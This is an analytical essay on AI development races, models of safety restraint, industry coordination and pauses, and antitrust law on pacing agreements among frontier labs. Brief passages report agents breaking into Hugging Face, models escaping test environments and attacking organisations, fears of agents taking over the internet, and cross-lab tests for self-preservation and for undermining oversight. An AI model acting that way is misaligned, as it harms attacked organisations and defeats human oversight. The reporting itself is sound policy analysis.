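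### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for any number of teams and for three levels of knowledge. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters more and cutting corners helps less. The table shows the chance of disaster from these formulas when e = 0.5.

| µ | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
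|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When every team knows every other team's capability, this is because the gap between the top two teams tends to be smaller in a larger field. With µ = 1, the average gap is 0.33 with two teams and 0.17 with five.

The effect reverses when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and the winner of a five-team race is rarely weak. The risk therefore falls from 3 per cent to 1 per cent as the number of teams rises from two to five.

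Knowledge also tends to increase the danger. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell when cutting corners would make the difference between winning and losing. But when a team learns about its rivals as well as itself, the additional knowledge can lower or raise the risk. With two teams, it lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent when µ is 1 and raises it from 3 to 10 per cent when µ is 5.

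In this simplified model, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards. They are all equally averse to losing, only the winner can cause a disaster, and there are no customers, courts or regulators. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, although in practice a more reliable AI system may also sell better. The percentages therefore show how incentives change with the number of teams and what they know, rather than estimating real risk.

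### What newer models add

Real companies can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that do this. Each firm chooses its speed of development at each moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the better of the two firms' models gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible, and that disaster would end both firms' profits.

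The outcome depends on the rate of disaster, λ. In the simplest version, λ is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, and two thresholds matter:

lower threshold = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper threshold = (1 − g)α

Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the danger thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The firms can't sustain restraint when the danger is below 0.5, but above 1 they can, and all-out racing is no longer stable. If safety research speeds up to 90 per cent of the firms' top speed, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so restraint becomes possible at much lower levels of danger.

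Between the thresholds, either racing or restraint can last. Both firms prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about by slowing down on its own, because the other may race ahead. Talks can help most here, since each firm mainly needs confidence that the other will hold back too. Company A was in the same position after its gain from being the only one to cut corners fell to 2.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its internal progress for long enough, it can build a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find that information usually increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use it only to decide how many corners to cut. Firms that can respond to each other can also use information to catch a rival breaking its word. Transparency is therefore more likely to help if it continues over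 time. A single disclosure that two companies are almost level could make matters worse.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models larger numbers of labs. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that three labs racing at full speed take 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model's useful results are its comparisons.

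| Arrangement | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 | 81% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

Gan explains the difference by asking how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab accepts it. Under a common rule, the answer is r, the monthly rate at which labs discount future profits. For a racing lab it is

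Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is that prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = 0.5, the racing lab's figure is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent. A month's delay must therefore remove 33 times as much danger to persuade a racing lab as it must under a common rule. One reason is that each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The larger one is that it doesn't want to lose the prize.

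In the model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than the common rule because its rivals slow down only partly or not at all. This result supports the petition's argument, but the model assumes the commercial pressure that produces it.

Gan's common rule is also extreme. Labs would use only 0.06 per cent of their computing power for research on new capabilities, and customers would wait nearly six years for the most advanced systems. The rule maximises the labs' joint payoff and leaves out what customers would lose by waiting. It depends on researchers making progress on safety during the delay. When Gan assumes that they learn nothing about safety, delay only prolongs the danger, and the labs wouldn't slow down even under a common rule.

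Openness could have the same effect as a common rule. Gan finds that if every lab published its discoveries about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. This would not require a dominant developer or an exclusive agreement. But labs that release model weights usually do so after a delay and keep some of their research private, so part of the race would remain. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published work too.

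### From sharing warnings to pausing together

Companies can cooperate without agreeing to slow down. The lightest form of cooperation is to warn each other of threats. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in late 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed an agreement to share information in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers weaknesses in models (such as ways around their safeguards), attempts to break into or manipulate models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm (such as help with biological weapons).

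The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged safety procedures, information about security flaws, and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The forum has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge how much this helped. A company gives up little by warning others about a jailbreak, and the warning can protect every member, so companies have few reasons to hold back. Developers outside the forum don't get the warnings, although the forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies.

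Testing each other's models requires more trust. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. They looked for flattery of users, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests and human oversight, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. VentureBeat reported that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were open to misuse.

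Customers were already using these models, so the tests came too late to prevent a dangerous release. Testing models before release would be more useful, but it would also reveal more of a company's plans to its main competitor. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a new testing deal. That month OpenAI also said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

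Common standards go further, because they can commit companies to the same tests and precautions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body without government oversight by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Experience in other industries suggests the lack of oversight could be a weakness. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect each other's plants, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The nuclear institute has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties.

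Sharing, testing and standards can all make safety work more productive, but they don't limit how fast companies develop new models. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if the labs kept to the same speed. But the labs feel safer and speed up, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent. These lighter forms of coordination still help in the model, but the speed-up cancels roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit.

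The heaviest form is a joint pause. Unlike the general slowdown that Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026, the scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett put forward in 2023 would begin only when a model failed a test. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and doesn't publish related research.
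3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

The third step, in which rivals also have to pause, deals with the collective action problem. A company that had to pause alone would lose ground, so it would have a reason not to look too hard for dangerous capabilities. With rivals paused too, it would lose less ground by finding one. But a company that was behind might welcome a failed test that also stopped the leader, so it would matter who ran the tests. The developers would also have to agree on what counts as a similar model. If the definition were too narrow, rivals could carry on with nearly the same work, and if it were too broad, one failed test could stop a lot of harmless research.

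Alaga and Schuett consider four ways to bring about such pauses: public pressure, a contract among developers, a shared auditor whom each developer hires separately, and a legal requirement. Competition law treats these very differently.

A pause also has to include every developer close behind the leaders. If one of them kept going, the leaders' lead would shrink, and in the race model they would have less room for safety when they resumed. A three-month pause that left out Moonshot AI, for example, could erase the leaders' entire lead over its best open-weight model.

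### Would independent rivals be safer?

Some people would rather rely on competition to make AI safe. Customers prefer products that work, and a company that sells dangerous ones can lose its reputation and face lawsuits. Drug companies also race to be first, yet they don't generally keep lowering their safety standards to get ahead. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers together make unsafe drugs too costly to sell.

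They expect these incentives to be weaker in AI. Most customers can't tell how safe a model is, and developers may not know either. An unsafe model can also harm people who never bought it, or cause more damage than the developer could pay for. A company worth $100 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage would bear at most a tenth of the cost.

Customers also reward the kinds of safety they value themselves. In the dispute over Anthropic's data retention, customers had good reasons to protect their privacy, but competition worked against a measure meant to detect serious misuse. Publishing cross-testing results could improve competition by showing buyers which models are safer. Liability and regulation could make developers pay for harm to people who aren't their customers.

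Another objection is that several independent labs can catch each other's mistakes. Suppose three labs test the same model and each misses 30 per cent of its flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 2.7 per cent of the flaws (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) will escape all three. An industry dominated by one lab would lose this protection. The 2025 exercise was possible only because two companies had strong models and their own ways of testing them.

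But the same labs also build models, and each new model is another chance for something to go wrong. If three labs each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 27 per cent. Gan tests a version of the model in which every additional lab brings its own danger. Labs may race less hard in response, but the total risk still rises with each lab added, up to the five in the calculation. Independent labs are therefore more valuable as testers than as builders, but they need some coordination to get the access to each other's models that testing requires.

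Coordination could, however, make the labs less independent. If a testing method that all three labs use misses 10 per cent of flaws, at least 10 per cent will get through however many labs run the test. Shared test questions create a similar problem if developers train their models on them, because a model can then pass without being safer. This could become a practical concern because the Frontier Model Forum has used its information-sharing agreement to develop common datasets for testing cyber and biological risks.

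The 2025 exercise partly avoided the problem because OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own tests. A standards body could do the same by setting a maximum level of risk and requiring several labs to check models against it by different methods. The labs would also need to keep some of their tests secret from each other. Even then, companies that hire each other's researchers and read the same papers may overlook the same flaw.

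## How a pacing agreement could shut others out

A pacing agreement is an understanding among developers to slow or pause work on more capable models. Joint pauses were discussed mostly in academic papers until 2026, when the heads of several frontier developers began to call for something similar. The companies have published proposals and made individual promises, but they have not published a joint agreement. Subscribers suing four of the companies believe those four reached one anyway, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

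### The proposals of 2026

The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, discussed a verified pause in an essay on AI systems that help build their successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public deliberation that was missing. Lawfare notes that Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause would have to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

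On 28 July employees of the leading labs published the petition "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The petition asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It did not ask for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI was similarly tentative, telling a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios reported.

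Dario Amodei went further on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to start slowing down now, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

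His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

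Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Elon Musk also responded favourably. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had recently proposed an industry standards body, which could be either a public-private partnership or self-regulatory. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not want to join an industry cartel, according to *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026).

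Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could coordinate. On Monday 14 September Altman wrote that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reportedly been working together on safety for several weeks (Information Age, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026). President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" the same week, so government support seemed unlikely to come soon.

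On 30 November Anthropic, acting alone, delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic's shares had begun trading eleven days earlier, after a record offering that raised $81 billion.

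The delay will probably have little effect on the pace of AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario that Gan used, modeled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks largely because Anthropic's research continues during that time.

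Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. The AI Futures Project expects that doing this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. Amodei wants a law that initially sets the wait at 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would cause a delay of about two months. The group favours an immediate pause in AI research, so it has no obvious reason to understate the effect of a short wait.

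### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the leading developers' plan "a cartel by any other name". Cohere competes with those developers, so his motives are as mixed as theirs. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said the developers were asking for barriers to entry as well as an antitrust exemption, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

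Zack Kass, who once led OpenAI's commercial side, told a conference in Australia that the labs "want to pass cartel-like policy". He predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would protect themselves by telling people that open-source models are no good. But Kass also thought that coordinated safety work was needed now, and that the labs had found more risk in their systems than they expected.

Anthropic had already answered part of this in July, writing that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", as Willison records. The same statement called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Distillation can breach a lab's terms of access. It is also one of the cheaper ways to catch up, so a crackdown would protect the leaders' position even without a ban on open-weights models.

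Kass also said that the labs could have paced themselves years ago. In his essay, Amodei reasonably argues that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, but he does not explain why the call for pacing came when Anthropic was ahead. Karpf believes Amodei is right about the dangers of a commercial race, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares.

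### Would the companies keep their places?

An agreement could preserve the companies' current ranking, depending on what it limited. Suppose a leader scores 100 on some scale of ability, a follower scores 90, and each gains 5 points a month.

| Rule | Leader after three months | Follower after three months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 115 | 105 | 10 |
| Both gain at most 2 points a month | 106 | 96 | 10 |
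| Nobody may exceed 105 | 105 | 105 | 0 |
| Only the leader gains at most 2 points a month | 106 | 105 | 1 |

A common speed limit leaves the gap at 10 points but makes it longer in time. The follower needs five months to reach the leader's present score under the limit, up from two without it. A common ceiling shortens the gap, because the leader has to stop and the follower doesn't. The last row shows the case that labs usually raise in reply to their critics, in which a pause that binds only the leaders lets everyone else catch up.

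Amodei has proposed rules of both kinds. In his September essay, he called for limits on the rate of progress and said that coordinated pacing could allow more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That phrase is the critics' best evidence, though it may mean only that no company should fall behind because it is careful. In November he proposed that the government block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. This ceiling would help followers unless the leaders' larger safety teams enabled them to satisfy the regulator sooner.

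The waiting period might also help followers. The leading developer can extend its lead if its best model speeds up its research, and a wait interrupts that process. Under Amodei's wording of the rule, nobody could use the new model to improve future frontier models during the wait, so a rival could not get ahead by buying access to it either.

Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. The effect on competition would depend on how the limit was set. Requiring every company to halve its use would still leave the largest with the most, while a single cap for all companies would constrain the largest first and might not affect a newcomer.

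Anthropic also has a safety argument for staying in front. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which a company adopts good practices and others copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei thinks this works better for the leading company, although being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can set an example from second place, and that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead encourages others to race as well. A company that believes its lead makes the world safer is unlikely to propose rules that would end that lead, however sincere it is.

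The agreement would freeze the ranking only if it limited speed rather than the level of ability, covered the challengers as well as the leaders, and lasted long enough for the extra months to matter to customers. The proposals so far do not settle any of these points.

### Thresholds and tests

Companies that help write a rule can suggest a threshold or a test that they already meet. Some bills apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to a Lawfare analysis, such limits protect smaller labs, though start-ups dispute this. A revenue threshold also misses a well-funded lab that has built a dangerous model but not yet sold anything. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that lab, as well as any small company with an equally capable model.

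A law that required approval only for models released after it took effect could favour the current leaders. They could go on selling their existing models, while a challenger would need permission to offer a model of equal ability. Amodei's proposals do not call for exempting existing models, but legislators often write such exemptions to avoid disrupting existing customers.

Evaluators could become a bottleneck in a similar way. Few organisations have the staff to work inside a frontier lab, and Anthropic has already begun working with some of them. If a release needed an evaluator's approval, a newcomer might have to wait until a team was free. No developer currently needs that approval.

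Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different objection, that voluntary evaluators have no power to punish developers. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks listen to supervisors because a regulator can punish them. The November essay partly answers this objection by proposing to make embedded evaluators compulsory and let the government block a model. These changes would make the scheme more effective, but they would also increase the harm done by any unfair threshold in it.

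### From a company's position to the law

Companies' proposals have already reached officials. On 4 August, a week after the employees' petition, Representative Josh Gottheimer endorsed it and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

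Neither case proves that a company wrote policy. Gottheimer also cited AI models that had escaped their test environments and attacked real organisations, which would have worried many legislators even without a petition. As with the European code of practice, better evidence would be a detail in the final rules that only the companies had asked for.

So far the companies' proposals differ in their details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares a federal framework OpenAI published in 2026 with one Anthropic released eight days later. The evaluator in OpenAI's framework cannot stop a company from deploying a model, while Anthropic's framework lets the government block or reverse a deployment. Anyone drafting a law can learn a lot from this disagreement, including what each company would find hard to accept.

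A pacing agreement could remove open disagreement among the labs. If they settled in private whether evaluators should have a veto, legislators would receive one answer backed by the whole industry and would have to work out for themselves what the losing side had argued. Officials would hear fewer positions, even with the same number of labs. The harm would be smaller if the labs published their disagreements along with the result.

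In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. He also says a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A mistake in the federal rules would then be easier to correct, because a state legislature or a court could still act on evidence that the companies had overlooked.

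### Who is missing from the talks

The reported safety talks involved OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not smaller developers, the businesses that buy AI or the people it affects. Technical talks about security can reasonably be small. A decision about how fast AI should develop is different because it also affects how long patients wait for new medicines and how much time workers have to prepare for changes to their jobs.

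Amodei agrees that society must have a say, and argues that pacing would allow more time for public debate. But more time would not by itself give anyone a vote, because a company could delay a model for six months, listen to nobody, and then release it unchanged.

Other countries have even less of a role. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises a policy essay that mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of benefits that a coalition might choose to share. Many of these countries have weak cyber defences and hospitals with little spare capacity, so they are among the most exposed to the dangers that a slowdown is meant to reduce. They might well favour a slower pace than the companies do, so leaving people out does not always bias a decision towards delay.

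This kind of exclusion would do lasting harm only if the companies settled important questions before anyone else could comment and later bodies treated the result as fixed. The first condition is plausible if the talks stay private, but there is little evidence on the second.

### How pacing differs from fixing prices

Price-fixing makes customers pay more for existing products. A pacing agreement delays better models but lets companies keep selling existing ones at whatever price customers will pay. Companies that fix prices also usually hide it, whereas Amodei published his plan and asked the government for permission.

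The earlier bargaining example shows who would lose from the delay. In that example, a model worth 100 to the buyer costs 20 to serve and sells for 30, while a rival's model is worth 70 and priced at 10. Suppose further research would make each model worth 20 more, while the rival's price and both serving costs stay the same.

| | Price of the leading model | Buyer's gain | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
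| Both companies improve their models | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| Both pause | 30 | 70 | 10 |
| Only the leader pauses | 20 | 80 | 0 |

When both companies pause, the buyer loses 20 and the leader's profit doesn't change. Competition would have passed the whole improvement to the buyer, so both sellers lose nothing by withholding it and save the cost of the research. A leader that pauses alone loses all its profit. The labs are therefore right that stopping alone is costly, but stopping together could suit them commercially, as their critics say.

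The example leaves out the new customers who would have come for a better model without a pause, and the danger the pause is meant to reduce. If a pause prevents a disaster, people who never bought AI benefit, as do the buyers who had to wait. Price-fixing has no comparable benefit for outsiders. Whether 20 is too much to give up depends on how much safer the pause makes everyone, which cannot be determined from the agreement's commercial effects.

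### Could an agreement last?

Agreements between competitors often break down because each can gain by cheating. In a standard economic model of when such agreements hold, n equal companies keep prices high and share a total profit of M in each period. A company that secretly cuts its price takes almost all of M for one period. The others then cut their prices too, and nobody makes a profit again.

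Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next period, so that a more patient company has a higher δ. Keeping the agreement is worth M/n now, δM/n from the next period, δ²M/n from the one after, and so on. The sum is M/n divided by (1 − δ), and it is at least as large as M if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With four companies δ must be at least 0.75, and with ten it must be at least 0.9. Collusion is harder in large groups because each member's share is smaller, while the reward for cheating is the same. A company that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year has a δ of about 0.91 if the others take a year to respond, which is just enough even for a group of ten. Impatience alone would therefore rarely prevent a few large developers from colluding.

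Cheating on a pacing agreement may bring a larger reward, however. A developer that secretly trains a better model might gain a lead that its rivals never close. If q is the chance that it then keeps the whole market for good, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (1 − 1/n) ÷ (1 − q)

With four companies and a 10 per cent chance that the cheat wins the whole market, the required δ rises from 0.75 to 0.83. At 25 per cent, no amount of patience is enough, because a one-in-four chance of the whole market is worth as much as a certain quarter of it, and the cheat also gets the first period's profit. Fear of a disaster has the opposite effect, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a company that expects winning the race to ruin it has less reason to cheat.

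Companies outside the agreement also threaten it. Suppose that each month there is a one-in-three chance that an outsider catches up and ends the agreement's benefits, which is roughly what a three-month lead would suggest. Even a very patient member would then value next month's profit at only two-thirds of this month's (δ ≈ 0.67). Four companies need a δ of at least 0.75, so their agreement would fail if they took a month to detect cheating. If they could detect it within a week, the chance of being overtaken in that time would be about one in thirteen, δ would be about 0.92, and even ten companies could sustain an agreement.

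Embedded evaluators could determine whether an agreement survives, because the speed of detecting breaches matters so much. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. But by confirming that nobody is training a forbidden model, they could also sustain an agreement that served only the companies. Their instructions would need to limit what they check and what they pass on to competitors.

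### Is an "AI OPEC" likely?

Hoffman's case against an AI version of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states that coordinates production, is based on Zuckerberg's refusal and the fierce rivalry among technology executives. The rivalry is weak evidence, because companies that dislike each other can still see that they would earn more by cooperating. Iran and Iraq both belonged to OPEC while they fought each other for eight years in the 1980s.

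Zuckerberg's refusal is a better reason for doubt. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's lab was using about as much computing power as Anthropic at the end of 2025, so it could keep going while the others slowed down. Moonshot and DeepSeek could too, within the limits of their chips. But Meta sells few models to businesses, and the three companies in the reported talks receive 95 per cent of business spending on API access, according to Menlo Ventures' 2026 figures, up from 88 per cent a year earlier. For some months, they could hold back the models that most business customers buy before an outsider was ready to replace them.

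A voluntary cartel therefore looks unlikely to last, though it could do some harm before it collapsed. A legal requirement would be much more durable, because a company that ignored it would face government enforcement rather than a price war. The rules in Amodei's November essay would apply to every frontier developer, including Meta, even if Zuckerberg opposed them.

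## What competition law allows rivals to agree

A pacing agreement could make everyone safer and still be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade in some way, since a company that promises its chips to one buyer can't sell them to another, so courts interpret the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. They mainly use two tests to identify these.

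Under the per se rule, courts treat a few kinds of agreement between rivals as illegal without considering the reasons for them, so good intentions are no defence. The rule covers rivals who agree to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, which means producing, developing or releasing less than they otherwise would.

Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then point to a benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that they could have achieved it with a milder restriction. Most plaintiffs fail at the first step, so the outcome often depends on which test the court applies.

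The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce these rules, but most antitrust lawsuits come from businesses and individuals, who can collect three times their loss. Suppose a pause made a chatbot subscription worth $1 a month less to each of ten million subscribers. Over a year they would lose $120 million, and the companies would owe them $360 million. The subscribers could collect all of it from any one of the companies.

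Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the legal risk of a joint pause grows with how firmly the labs commit to each other.

### A lab that pauses alone

A company that decides on its own to stop training a model has made no agreement, so section 1 doesn't apply. Anthropic's delay in November appears to have been such a decision.

Several companies may even pause at the same time, provided each decides separately. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued telephone companies that had stayed out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the lawsuit because the customers offered no facts suggesting that the companies had agreed to do this, and each could have made the same choice on its own. Labs may likewise watch and respond to each other, as the two firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

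However, courts can infer an agreement from circumstances. One sign is that each company did something that made little sense unless its rivals did the same. The labs have made this easier to argue by insisting that a company gains nothing by stopping alone. If four of them stopped in the same week, a plaintiff would cite those statements as evidence of an agreement.

A conditional promise to pause is legally riskier than an unconditional decision to do so. In its essay on AI that builds its own successors, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. If a rival accepted, this could become an agreement. Under a separate law on unfair methods of competition, the FTC can act even against an invitation that nobody accepts. In 2010 it accused the truck rental company U-Haul of inviting its rival Budget to raise prices, partly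 through remarks on a call with investors.

OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it instead, which raises a similar problem. Felstead points out that the other developer would presumably have to agree to the help, and the two would then have an agreement under which OpenAI stops making a competing product.

### Sharing safety information

Courts usually judge exchanges of information by the rule of reason, and Felstead expects most joint testing and incident reporting to be lawful under that standard. A warning about a jailbreak reveals little about the sender's business, but sharing planned prices or release dates could help rivals avoid competing with each other, even if they never promise to.

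Tests of unreleased models are harder to classify. The tester has to see what the model can do, which may also reveal when its developer will launch it and whose customers it will attract. Companies can limit the problem by giving access only to outside evaluators, or to staff with no part in product decisions, and by letting them share only the safety findings.

The International Center for Law & Economics told the US competition agencies that the worst harm from legal uncertainty is that companies narrow, delay or abandon joint projects. It cited the 2025 tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, which covered only public models. Fear of antitrust law may explain that limit, but so may commercial secrecy.

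In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese companies that copied their models. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to judge the arrangement but said the division monitored such matters. He was open to "creative solutions" as long as the division could still crack down on unlawful collaboration.

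A week later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the administration would help companies coordinate against distillation. His encouragement does not give them antitrust immunity. Assefi's remarks may no longer reflect the antitrust division's thinking, because Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct control of the division in late June, as Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reported.

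Sharing details of fraudulent accounts would resemble other security warnings. A joint decision to refuse certain customers would carry more legal risk. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against them and held that even unlawful copying would not have justified the agreement. Courts have since become more willing to hear reasons for joint refusals to sell, but labs that blacklisted a suspected copier together would still have to explain why their case was different.

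### Separate contracts with a common auditor

In one version of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, each lab hires the same auditor and promises to pause if its own model fails a test or the auditor reports that a rival's has. The labs make no contract with each other. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement, particularly if the auditor is independent and the tests are objective. But one lab's failure would still stop another lab's work, much as an output restriction would.

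Separate contracts may also give the labs less protection than they expect. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to set minimum ticket prices for later showings of their films. The letter named all eight as recipients, and they largely complied. The Supreme Court found an agreement among the distributors without direct evidence of one, because each knew that the others had received the request and that the plan needed their cooperation. Labs that signed matching contracts with one auditor would also know that the others had been asked to sign and that the plan needed their cooperation.

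The labs could drop the second promise, so that each paused only when its own model failed. That would be much safer legally, but the scheme would no longer protect a careful lab from losing ground to its rivals.

### A formal pause

A written agreement to stop developing and releasing models would be the hardest to defend. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

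The same case might help the labs a little. The National Collegiate Athletic Association had limited how many football games universities could show on television. The Court applied the rule of reason anyway, because college football can't exist unless rival teams agree on some rules, such as the number of players. A lab would have to argue that nobody could sell frontier AI without similar agreements, which is difficult while several companies are selling it without them. The argument might be easier to make after a serious accident, but the lab could still lose under the rule of reason, as the NCAA did.

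A more direct obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineering society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so the Court refused to consider a claim that competition itself was too dangerous for one profession. The labs' main argument for pacing, that a race makes them careless, is very similar.

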